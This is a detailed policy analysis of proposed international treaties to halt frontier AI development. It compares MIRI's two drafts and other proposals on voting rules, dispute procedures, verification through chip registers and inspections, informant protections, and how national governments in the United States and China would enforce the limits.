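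If nearly every government is willing to act on good evidence, the voting rule makes little difference unless the accused has a veto. The rule matters much more when governments are reluctant. Suppose inspectors catch four in five violations and punishment always follows a ruling. In the right-hand column, a majority council could deter an outsider with a loss of about 0.6 times the gain from cheating (G), while a two-member consensus council would need a loss of about 2.5G.

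These figures make the majority rule look better than it is, because allied governments do not vote independently. A majority can also rule for political reasons that a compliant state broke the limits, and the council may then recommend military action against that state. A government that expects to be outvoted has good reason to want a veto even if it intends to comply.

### From complaint to ruling

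Both MIRI drafts use the same dispute procedure, set out in Article XI:

1. A party that suspects a violation notifies the accused state and informs the Director-General and the council.
2. The accused acknowledges the notice within 36 hours and explains itself within 5 days.
3. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can ask the council to help resolve it, and can request a challenge inspection.
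4. The council shares the relevant information it has. It may also ask its technical staff to gather documents, hold closed sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the council decides that the state broke the treaty, it may require more monitoring or tighter restrictions, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions.

Only the accused state has to meet deadlines; the council can take as long as it likes to rule. Suppose a state used 39,000 H100s, which could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. In the five days allowed for an explanation, they would complete about a sixth of the run, already some 17 times the threshold above which training is banned. If the council then deliberated for four weeks, the run would finish before the ruling, even if the accuser had noticed it on the first day.

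Article XI also allows the suspected activity to continue while the case is open. It sets no consequence for missing a deadline and no standard of proof. The accuser does not have to prove intent but must convince the council that the run took place.

Scher and colleagues based the procedure on the CWC, which gives an accused state up to 10 days to explain itself. They halved this to five days because AI develops quickly, and think even five may be too long. They hope rulings will come fast enough for states to wait for one before taking Protective Actions, but accept that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it thinks its security requires.

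Neither draft includes the Chemical Weapons Convention's (CWC) remedy for a stalled case. Under the CWC, an accuser can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation. The council has 24 hours to forward the request, and the accused then has 10 days to answer. If the concern remains unresolved 60 days after the request, the accuser can ask for a special session of the conference of all members. Sixty days would be too long in a dispute over a training run, but the September draft has a conference and could use the same rule with a shorter limit. The November draft has no conference. Scher and colleagues suggest that their council could take its recommendations to the UN, as the CWC's council can, but it can make a recommendation only if the United States and China both agree.

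A default rule would put more pressure on the council to act. The September draft already treats 30 days of silence on a training request as approval. For accusations, the chips at a suspected site could stay off by default until the council clears them, so that delay would hurt the accused instead of helping it. However, a rival could then shut down a lawful data centre by making a false accusation. The council would have to check quickly for credible evidence and penalise accusations made in bad faith.

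### The same accusation under both drafts

Suppose an engineer gives Japan evidence that 10,000 H100 chips are running in an undeclared building. Under either draft, Japan can file a complaint if it is a party. The accused state then has five days to explain, and in this example it denies everything.

If the building is in the United States, Japan can still win under the September draft. Eight council members are enough to send inspectors and to rule that the United States broke the treaty. Some of America's allies would probably have seats and might abstain, but no single government could stop the case. The council could then order the United States to give up the chips, but it has no means of taking them. In practice, the ruling would give other governments something to cite when they imposed sanctions.

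Under the November draft, if the United States refused to approve an inspection of an American site, Japan would have nowhere else to take its complaint. The technical body would give its full records to the United States and China, while Japan would get only what the council considered appropriate. China would see all the evidence and could respond on its own, but it could also agree to ignore the American site if the United States ignored a Chinese one. A council that decided by majority vote would make that deal harder to keep, because other members could pursue both cases.

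If the building is instead in a smaller state with no seat on either council, the September procedure barely changes. A ruling still takes eight votes, and the accused state can lobby the ten elected members. A powerful ally on the council could give it only one vote. Under the November draft, the United States and China could decide the case quickly if they agreed. The accused state would have no vote and no appeal, and it could lose its chips on weak evidence if neither power had a reason to protect it. If it were a close partner of one of them, that power could veto the ruling.

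The November draft is therefore weakest against the two countries where most frontier development takes place, and works best against states that neither of them wants to protect. This weakness would matter most in the early years, because Scher and colleagues expect the next developer outside those two countries to need a couple of years to catch up. Until then, the council would be unable to decide the most dangerous cases.

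Taiwan poses a problem for both drafts because it makes most of the world's AI chips but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty without being a party. But Article XI allows only parties to bring complaints, so Taiwan could not file one. China would sit on the council that judged complaints about Taiwanese chip factories.

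### The IAEA's finding on Iran

A council without vetoes can also take years to rule. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, which requires it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Nineteen of the 35 members voted for the resolution, three (Russia, China and Burkina Faso) voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. The finding rested on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. The Board had passed several milder resolutions over those years, but took about six years to find a breach.

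China's vote alone would have blocked this finding under the November draft's consensus rule. The same level of support would have been just enough under the September draft, since 19 out of 35 is about the same share as eight out of 15.

The Board could have voted on a breach much earlier, but many of its members preferred to keep negotiating. An AI council might rule faster because it would often face a simpler question, such as whether a cluster is on the register, whereas the Iranian case involved traces of uranium from work done many years before. But governments would have the same diplomatic reasons to put off a ruling, and neither MIRI draft would require them to vote.

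### Proposals that leave the ruling to others

Miotti's 2023 compute cap draft leaves the enforcement agency to later talks and specifies no members, voting rule or deadline for it. Until the agency exists, states would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, so an accused government could refuse arbitration. Reports of dangerous projects would go to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The yearly conference has no stated power to rule on a violation.

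*A Narrow Path* places international institutions in the second phase of its plan, after countries have passed their own laws. It envisions a supervising commission, and its executive summary calls for an oversight system that can survive geopolitical rivalry. The summary does not cover how such a body would vote or how a state could contest its findings, the rules that rivalry would strain most.

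The Conditional Treaty leaves the ruling to national AI safety institutes. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution could do the inspections, which might reduce suspicion between states. Their list of provisions has no procedure for challenging another country's institute. If American officials believed that a Chinese institute had cleared a dangerous model, they could protest, but no international body would decide who was right, so China would not need a veto to avoid an adverse ruling.

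CIGI comes closest to proposing a court. Under a safety protocol to its *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, an adjudicator would hear disputes between states, send its findings to a political council and recommend remedies or penalties. A powerful state might still block sanctions in the council, but it could less easily prevent an independent finding, which would help countries outside the dispute decide whom to believe.

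The proposal does not settle who would appoint the adjudicator, whether states would have to accept its jurisdiction, or how the council would vote. Cass-Beggs and colleagues advise creating only a conference of member states at first, so that governments can agree on the convention quickly. A state that declined the later protocol would not be under the adjudicator's jurisdiction.

Trade agreements offer a precedent for weakening a veto. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a ruling needed consensus, so the losing government could block it. Under the World Trade Organization, which replaced that system in 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the November draft had a similar rule, the technical body's finding of a breach would stand unless the United States and China both rejected it.

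A state could still obstruct rulings by blocking appointments. The WTO's appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. Under the November draft, either council member could block the appointment of a Director-General, since the council decides by consensus, and the draft names nobody to run the technical body if the post is empty.

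## How would inspectors find a hidden violation?

The November 2025 MIRI draft combines many checks, from a chip register to asylum for informants, to raise p, the chance of detection in the deterrence test. Most of these checks track hardware. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the organisation's scientific advisers, the computing clusters used for frontier AI are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.

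A government that wanted to cheat could misuse chips that inspectors already watch, or use chips they don't know about. The register and on-site monitoring deal mainly with known chips. Finding unknown chips requires intelligence agencies, informants and inspectors who can demand entry at short notice.

### The chip register

Each party has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every covered chip cluster on its territory, move the chips into declared facilities and submit a register. The register lists the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips, and how they connect to one another. States must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, even within their own borders, and the technical body must approve the move. Instead of approval, the September draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website requires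 only that inspectors have a chance to watch the move. Broken chips count as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, so a state cannot write off good chips as scrap.

The register makes some violations easy to prove. An inspector who finds 17 H100s at an unlisted address has found a breach, whatever the chips are used for. But each state compiles its own register, and a cheating state would omit any chips it wanted to hide.

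Sales records offer a partial check. Scher and colleagues note that NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for making the most advanced ones, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Both MIRI drafts would put monitors at chip factories and track each new chip until a declared facility installs it. For chips already sold, investigators would compare several years of sales records with the registers. Smuggling weakens this check. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and even the lower figure would fill ten clusters of 10,000 chips.

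The 120-day deadline also conflicts with a schedule in the draft's appendix. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the smallest covered clusters, so a state that kept to this schedule would miss the treaty's deadline by more than a year and a half. Between the deadline and the end of that schedule, a rival that found an unreported cluster could not be sure whether a university had forgotten to report it or an army had hidden it, and the treaty would treat both as the same violation. Separate deadlines for each size would fix the conflict, though Scher and colleagues warn that a staged approach gives states more opportunity to hide chips.

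### Inside declared data centres

Every declared cluster would have continuous on-site monitoring. Inspectors could work there in person, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use, heat and network traffic. Scher and colleagues cite the IAEA as a precedent, since it monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

The monitors mainly have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so a data centre with deliberately slow cabling can run a chatbot but cannot easily train the next version. Training runs in the permitted range need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and the operator must submit all code and data in advance. The technical body can also ask for copies of the model at any stage of training.

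Operators would have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors could check by repeating some of the work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a version of this for rival states that could be added quickly to existing data centres. It works roughly as follows:

1. The operator declares each job that the chips have run.
2. Devices attached to the network record the data that passes through it.
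3. Trusted computers repeat declared jobs. Neither government would trust the other's machines, so each supplies its own.
4. The two sides cross-check the results under rules that keep the contents confidential.

Inspectors can catch a fairly small deception by repeating a modest number of declared jobs. Suppose an operator spends 5 per cent of its chip time on forbidden training and declares that time as ordinary work. If inspectors repeat n randomly chosen jobs, each representing an equal share of chip time, and a repeat always exposes a false declaration, they catch the operator with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Sixty repeats give a 95 per cent chance. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 5 per cent of chip time would be enough to break the training ban in under three days, so inspectors would need to sample jobs almost daily.

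The draft requires operators to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify, so operators bear the consequences of secrecy. But it relaxes monitoring where a violation would be most worrying. Sensitive facilities, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, could have more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Few governments would sign without some such exception, though it also gives a cheating government an obvious place to put a forbidden project.

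### Searching for undeclared clusters

Outside declared sites, the draft relies on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote intelligence. Large clusters are hard to hide because AI chips use so much electricity. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 need 7 megawatts before cooling, and they also need substations and power lines that satellites can photograph. A hundred H100s need 70 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building.

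The table combines Scher and colleagues' expectations about detection with their assumed training speeds. The last column extends their figures to a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for the training ban.

| Undeclared cluster, in H100-equivalents | How hard it is to find | Time to reach the ban (10²⁴ FLOP) | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
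| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 1.2 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |

A state with 1,000 hidden chips could break the ban in less than two weeks with a fair chance of escaping notice. But a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take years unless the state used a cluster big enough for satellites to find. Inspectors are therefore most likely to detect the projects that matter most, unless training methods become much more efficient. Detection also has to be quick, because an agency that took six months to identify a cluster of 10,000 chips would be too late to stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

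Both MIRI drafts forbid parties to interfere with one another's surveillance or to deliberately conceal anything from it. The wording comes from Cold War missile treaties. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, reported that all ten non-interference clauses and all seven concealment bans in its treaty data were in bilateral agreements. It concluded that a multilateral AI treaty protecting such surveillance would be novel and helpful. Scher and colleagues, however, cite similar language in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral but has never entered into force.

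Only some states can afford this kind of surveillance. The November draft allows parties to share their intelligence but doesn't require it, so a country without satellites would mostly depend on the United States or China for information about the other. The two powers would be more reassured, because each could verify compliance separately without having to trust an international agency. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring foreign computing power, which would be useful with or without a treaty.

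Several checks together can make detection likely even if each is mediocre. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together miss one in eight. Real checks would miss more because they are not fully independent. A government that could disguise a building from satellites would probably also falsify the purchase records and choose its staff carefully.

### Informants and researchers

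A hidden data centre needs engineers, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might object to the project and report it. The November draft protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. Confidentiality agreements cannot bind them, and parties must offer them asylum and help them travel safely. Retaliation is itself a violation. Scher and colleagues added these terms because nothing in the NPT protects informants from their own governments.

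The more people a secret project employs, the more likely it is that someone will report it. As a rough illustration, if a project employs 500 people and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent. With 20 employees it is under 10 per cent. Governments also have experience in keeping large military projects secret, and they would hire people who agreed with the project or would fear for relatives at home if they reported it. A promise of asylum would help informants only after they had left the country.

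The draft does not offer rewards to informants. Scher and colleagues considered paying them but thought that governments might see this as paying citizens to betray their own country. Enforcement of the protections for informants is also weak against the two leading powers, because both must consent to a finding of retaliation. An informant in either country would rely on the other country's protection, much as Cold War defectors did.

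Inspectors would also interview researchers who have worked on restricted topics or now work in related fields. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Tracking that many people is feasible. If a dozen well-known specialists in one country left their jobs and stopped publishing, foreign agencies would want to know why. American and Chinese officials would conduct the interviews, but the researcher's home state may supervise "to ensure no misconduct". The interviews may therefore reveal less than the tracking, since few people would describe a secret government project in front of an official from that government.

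### Entry at 24 hours' notice

When intelligence or an informant points to a particular building, a party can request a challenge inspection. Once the council calls for one, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials from another party may search people and vehicles as they leave. The inspectors must be acceptable to both the accused state and the state that requested the inspection. No party has to allow more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

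An accused state could erase computer records in a day, but it could not remove a large cluster unnoticed. Ten thousand H100s fill 1,250 standard eight-chip servers, and each would have to pass the people watching the gate. The inspection therefore works best against undeclared sites, where the presence of the chips is already a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives an accused state longer, up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country, and lets it log off computer systems to protect secrets. If an AI treaty copied the log-off rule, a suspect could hide much of the evidence.

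The accused state could cause more delay by rejecting inspectors. The technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors, but the draft has no rule for a state that rejects everyone available. Under the CWC, a state may strike names from the list in advance but cannot object to listed inspectors after it receives notice of an inspection.

A state could also refuse to let inspectors in. In 1993, the IAEA demanded a special inspection in North Korea, partly on the basis of intelligence from member states. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. Refusing entry would violate either MIRI draft, but neither requires the council to assume that the building contains what the accuser alleged. The drafts already presume that an unauthorised run above the limits aims at superintelligence. A similar presumption about buildings that inspectors are barred from entering would give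 a guilty state less to gain by refusing.

The limit of 20 inspections a year prevents harassment, but whether it is high enough depends on the quality of the intelligence. Suppose a country has 200 buildings that use a suspicious amount of power, and one of them hides a cluster. Twenty random inspections would have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. If intelligence analysts had a 90 per cent chance of flagging the building with the cluster and wrongly flagged one in ten of the others, they would flag about 21 buildings. Inspecting 20 of those would find the cluster about 87 per cent of the time.

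### Three rules for starting an inspection

Under the CWC, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council stops it. Stopping it requires three-quarters of all council members (31 of 41) to vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Both MIRI drafts cite the CWC as the model for their challenge inspections, but they require the council to approve an inspection before it can go ahead. The September 2025 draft requires a majority, while the November draft requires consensus, so both the United States and China have to approve.

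Suppose governments are reluctant, and each council member not involved in the dispute has an independent 40 per cent chance of supporting an inspection. Everyone votes, and those who don't support the inspection vote against it.

| Rule | Votes that decide | Chance that the inspection proceeds | If the accused sits on the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWC | 31 of 41 to stop it | 97% | 98% |
| September 2025 MIRI draft | 8 of 15 to approve it | 21% | 15% |
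| November 2025 MIRI draft | Both members to approve it | 16% | 0% |

Governments vote in blocs, so the exact percentages mean little, but when governments are reluctant, an inspection is far more likely to proceed under the CWC's rule than under either draft's. The two drafts also set no deadline for the council's decision. The 24 hours begin only when the council calls for the inspection, and each day the members debated, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would do nearly enough computation to reach the training ban's threshold.

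Making inspections easy to launch is not enough. In the CWC's first 25 years, no member requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States publicly accused several members, including Russia and Syria, of breaking the convention. A request is a serious accusation, and the accused may respond with a request of its own. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can claim innocence. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. Fear of a rival's sudden advance in AI might overcome this reluctance, but the drafters have no example of challenge inspections working.

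Inspections that don't imply an accusation have been much more common. Under the START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union's successor states carried out hundreds in the first few years. Its successor, New START, let each side make up to 18 a year at declared bases without a vote or an allegation. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored the verification terms of 31 arms control agreements on six features, including whether inspections are automatic or need a request.

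The November draft's annual limit of 20 could become a quota in the same way. The United States and China could each inspect 20 sites of its choice in the other's territory, declared or not, without the council's consent. A veto could then no longer block the search for evidence, even if it could still block the ruling. The drawback is that each country could use its quota to inspect the other's military laboratories. Under START, inspectors went to agreed missile sites, and neither government could demand access to whatever building it chose. A compromise might limit the quota to buildings with a power supply above a certain size, since only those could hold a dangerous cluster.

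### What the other proposals specify

Miotti's 2023 compute cap draft relies on states to report their own hardware and leaves investigations to a later protocol. It says verification must be able to detect secret facilities but does not explain how. The draft sets no deadline for the first report and no minimum size for the "large" concentrations of hardware that states must declare. It also gives investigators no right of entry, so until the protocol exists, a state could refuse to admit them without violating the treaty.

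Miotti's draft also promises "appropriate protections" for whistleblowers who report dangerous work to the state or to a trusted international body, but it doesn't define those protections or mention asylum. If the state is running the forbidden project, only reporting to the international body would help, and the agency most likely to fill that role would not yet exist. The draft goes further than the MIRI drafts by requiring civilian developers to report suspected violations and evidence of dangerous capabilities, so an engineer's employer would also have a duty to report.

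Scholefield and colleagues recommend a longer list of checks for the Conditional Treaty: reporting of chip sales, customs and financial records, remote monitoring of data centres and their energy use, and on-site inspections, routine or by challenge. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would verify their customers' identities and report how much computation each one used. These customer reports would catch a company that trained a large model on rented chips, which a register of chip locations alone would miss, but not a government that trained one in its own data centre.

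Scholefield and colleagues would let an international institution do the inspections, but they do not specify who may request a challenge inspection, who approves it or how soon the accused must open the site. Since the Conditional Treaty leaves rulings to national safety institutes, an inspector sent by one country would have no obvious authority in another. This lack of detail is easier to excuse than in Miotti's draft, because they offer a list of provisions, not a finished text.

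The summary of *A Narrow Path* does not go into inspection procedure. The paper aims for oversight that survives geopolitical rivalry, which is a demanding goal because inspections have tended to break down when rivalry was worst. For example, Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and refused further inspections.

### Which checks could start now

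Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible methods, followed by remote sensing, inspections and, last, mechanisms built into hardware. MIRI classes in-person inspection as a low-tech method. Inspectors can count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. This requires no new technology, but it is politically harder than satellite photography because it needs a detailed agreement on access.

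Mechanisms inside the chips would be more convenient, because they could report where the chips are and what they are doing without a resident inspector. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier estimate that a design able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, while less secure versions might take months. They did not shorten the estimate because they knew of no significant progress in the year after it appeared. Once the design was ready, manufacturers would have to build it into new chips, which might take four years, or technicians would have to retrofit old ones, which Scher and colleagues think could take one or two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

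| Check | When it could start | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, customs and financial records | Now | Smuggled chips |
| Satellites and power monitoring | Now | Weak below about 10,000 chips |
| Inspectors and cameras | Once states agree on access | Sites that the host state closes |
| Network recording and repeated workloads | After testing; designed for existing data centres | Declared chips only |
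| Secure mechanisms in chips | Two to five years, plus installation | Chips outside the programme |

The fourth row is the most uncertain. Cankaya published the proposal as a working paper in June 2026 and invites other researchers to dispute its design. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent approaches, some based on chips, some on separate monitoring devices and some on personnel. They warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. The Institute for Progress recommends that the American government coordinate the building of a fully verifiable data centre and fund verification research. A working example would persuade a sceptical government more than another design would, because both sides could try to defeat its verification before relying on it.

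A treaty signed tomorrow would therefore rely on human inspectors at first. This would work for the largest data centres because there are few of them, but inspectors would have to be present continuously, and each of the two powers would need its own. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's June data, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The November draft assigns most inspections to states, yet it calls for the constant monitoring that agencies such as the IAEA have usually done. The technical body would have to build that capacity from nothing during the 120 days.

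### Models that are already running

All these checks are meant to detect chips or new training. The MIRI drafts let people keep using models that existed before the treaty, on the assumption that such use is fairly harmless. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. They added that verifying that nobody is training a new model is much easier than verifying that an existing model is not doing dangerous work, such as AI research.

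That assumption is out of date. By late 2026, AI wrote most of the leading companies' code and did a growing share of their research. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relied on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research. The drafts permit whatever models exist when they take effect, so a treaty signed now would leave much more capable AI researchers in legal use than one signed in 2025.

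A government could set such models to work on better training methods in a declared data centre, and inspectors would have no forbidden training run to find. The drafts ban much of this research, but their checks on it depend on people. Interviewers look for missing specialists, and the protections for informants rely on a secret project having many employees. If 20 people directing AI models could replace the team of 500 in the earlier example, the chance that somebody reports the project would fall from 92 per cent to under 10 per cent. The government would still need to test its ideas in experiments, and the training limits would slow the larger ones. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and the government could do many of them.

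To detect this research, inspectors would have to know what the models were working on. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of MIRI acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones. A request to make a program run faster, for instance, could come from a bank or from a laboratory improving its training code. Many AI companies already screen requests for signs that a customer is trying to build a biological weapon, but under a treaty the operator itself may be the suspect, and it could turn off its own filter. Foreign inspectors would need access to the requests themselves, which would include medical records, trade secrets and military plans.

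If the rule on switching off unverifiable chips were applied to AI research done by existing models, it could close most large data centres and end the ordinary uses of AI that the drafters meant to preserve. The technical body could avoid this by approving a narrow list of uses, or by limiting how many copies of a capable model may run at once. Either measure would need new inspection methods and much closer supervision of private companies. The United States and China could also each veto an order to switch off their own chips.

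## How would each government enforce the limits on its own companies and researchers?

A treaty binds the states that join it, but private companies train most of the leading AI models. OpenAI would not be a party to any of the proposed agreements, and an international inspector could not arrest its staff. Every proposal therefore relies on governments to pass laws that make the limits binding on companies and researchers in their territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention likewise requires each member to make the forbidden activities crimes under its own law and to set up a national authority. More than two decades after the convention took effect, dozens of members still lacked complete legislation.

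Domestic enforcement can fail because a government is too weak to control its companies, or because it could stop a company but would rather protect it, perhaps hoping to benefit from its work. Stronger national laws help with the first problem but do little about the second, because the government decides whether to use them.

### Licences and criminal penalties

*A Narrow Path* has the most detailed plan for national enforcement. In its first phase, Phase 0, each country would set up an AI regulator independent enough from politicians to act against powerful companies. The regulator could shut down training runs, revoke licences, have teams dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets.

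ControlAI's brief for governments, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, proposes that national AI safety institutes become regulators and issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who needs it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | A plan for reducing risks, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and checks on customers' identities |
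| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Continued safety; approval is automatic if capabilities barely rise |

ControlAI's threshold for a compute licence is about the 16-bit computing power of 100 H100s. At the training speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of that size would take more than three years to reach the threshold for a training licence. But it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the MIRI drafts ban training, in about four months. A country that adopted ControlAI's thresholds and then joined a MIRI-style treaty would have to tighten its law, or its companies could legally do what the treaty forbids.

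The regulator would also prohibit four kinds of AI at any scale: systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems that can escape their designated environments, systems that improve or develop other AI, and "unbounded" systems, whose developers cannot make a robust case that the system will not use dangerous capabilities. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licences and AI systems and face criminal prosecution.

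*Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024) argued that meeting these conditions would be fairly costly and unpopular. It would be more costly now, because a ban on AI that develops other AI would outlaw much of the leading companies' daily work. If the whole industry were breaking the law, the regulator would have to choose whom to prosecute, and politicians would want to influence that choice.

The MIRI drafts leave more to each government. Article IX requires every party to create or empower a domestic agency that punishes forbidden AI research, with penalties severe enough to deter it. The agency must also explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields and give them a secure way to report accidental discoveries. A scientist who found a much cheaper training method could report it without publishing it. But the article sets no minimum penalty, so one country could imprison offenders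 while another fined them a token amount.

The September draft partly compensates by letting the international agency place its own auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Its notes also suggest governments might extend the definition of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence. The International Criminal Court, which tries such crimes, would be of limited use because neither the United States nor China is a member.

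The Conditional Treaty gives states "ultimate responsibility" for carrying out a pause, but Scholefield and colleagues do not specify an enforcement agency or a penalty. Ideally, they would apply the treaty to government and military models as well as commercial ones, which would require governments to halt their own development.

### How large must a domestic penalty be?

The deterrence test applies to companies as well as states. If a company expects a forbidden model to double its value, its gain (G) equals what it would lose by being dissolved (L), so the threat of dissolution deters if the chance of punishment (pq) is at least 50 per cent. A fine worth 5 per cent of the company's value would deter only if pq were above 95 per cent.

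Prison sentences could deter violations even at lower odds of punishment, because a researcher usually gains much less from a violation than the company does. The threat of prison would also affect a small group of people with scarce skills. David Luan, who then led Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with an enormous computing budget to develop a frontier model. A company would struggle to replace these people if they resigned for fear of prosecution, though it could replace most other employees.

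### A Narrow Path and Chinese institutions

In 2025, a critic tested Phase 0 against the way China governs its industries, as part of a policy exercise that ControlAI co-hosted. The critic identified four assumptions in the plan that might not hold there.

The plan assumes that a regulator can be independent. China tried to create an independent regulator for its electricity industry in the early 2000s, without success. The commission never gained control of electricity prices, and the government merged it into another agency in 2013. In 2020, regulators blocked the share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulation. The critic attributes the decision to pressure from the central authorities. Chinese AI regulators also tend to enforce rules in campaigns, selectively and unevenly, when the state or the Communist Party demands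 it. Under similar pressure, an AI regulator might accept an under-reported training run, then a rigged safety test, and so on until a company was close to superintelligence.

Local officials in China are another weak point. The central government rewards them for growth and investment, so they have reason to protect a successful AI company from inspectors. During the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials in Anhui and Guizhou already support local AI and cloud computing businesses, and Beijing would need their help to police data centres under an AI treaty.

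The plan also relies on companies to police themselves through oversight committees and compliance training. As a counterexample, the critic cites the Chinese retailer Pinduoduo, whose apps exploited flaws in Android to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps. An AI company with equally weak internal controls could train several models below the licensing threshold on chips bought through unofficial channels, pass a basic audit, and then merge them into a more capable system.

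Phase 0 assumes the government itself is committed and leaves defection by states to the next phase. China still has trouble making advanced chips at scale, so it has reason to keep its access to foreign markets. Once it could supply itself, it would lose less by breaking the treaty. The critic says the same of the United States, which already leads in the technology.

The pollution and Pinduoduo cases suggest that Beijing can lose track of what companies and local officials do. The Ant case suggests almost the opposite, because two days before trading was due to start, the government stopped one of the largest share sales ever planned. A regulator that takes political orders can be very effective when the leadership wants a company stopped, but it is weak when the leadership wants the company to continue. In that situation, an independent regulator might have been the only domestic obstacle.

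The critic doesn't rule out a treaty with China, but suggests that it require competence, transparency and outside checks instead of independent regulators. The proposed model is China's civil nuclear industry, whose regulators belong to Party-led ministries but work alongside IAEA inspectors. This precedent is limited because China, as one of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, chooses which facilities to offer for inspection, while an AI treaty would need access to the sites China would least like to offer.

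Bilge and Kasten, who co-wrote the plan, gave feedback on the critique. The best defence of the wider project is that a treaty need not depend on independent regulators. The MIRI drafts require a domestic agency but not an independent one, and foreign inspectors would check declared data centres themselves. The critique is therefore more damaging to plans such as Phase 0 and the Conditional Treaty, which rely on national bodies to make the crucial judgement.

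### Would American regulators be more independent?

The critic also suggests that the United States and its leading AI companies may be a bigger obstacle to AI governance than China. American policy in 2026 gives that view some support. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary system for sharing new models with federal evaluators and ruled out interpreting it as mandatory licensing. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American AI leadership, a motive one would expect in a government that shields its companies.

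The US government has also shown that it can act quickly against one of its own AI companies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) described the result as a licensing system in practice.

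The Anthropic case shows that the US government can take a leading company's models out of use without a new regulator. It is weaker evidence that the government could enforce a training cap. Export controls restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, and a company that trains a model secretly at home may not be transferring anything. The withdrawal also lasted only 19 days, whereas a treaty might require restraint for decades. And the decision came from a department that answers to the president, who could reverse it for political reasons.

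Foreign governments would also have trouble judging how the system works. In early November 2026, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Without that information, a Chinese official could not tell whether American evaluators had examined a model thoroughly or approved it with little scrutiny.

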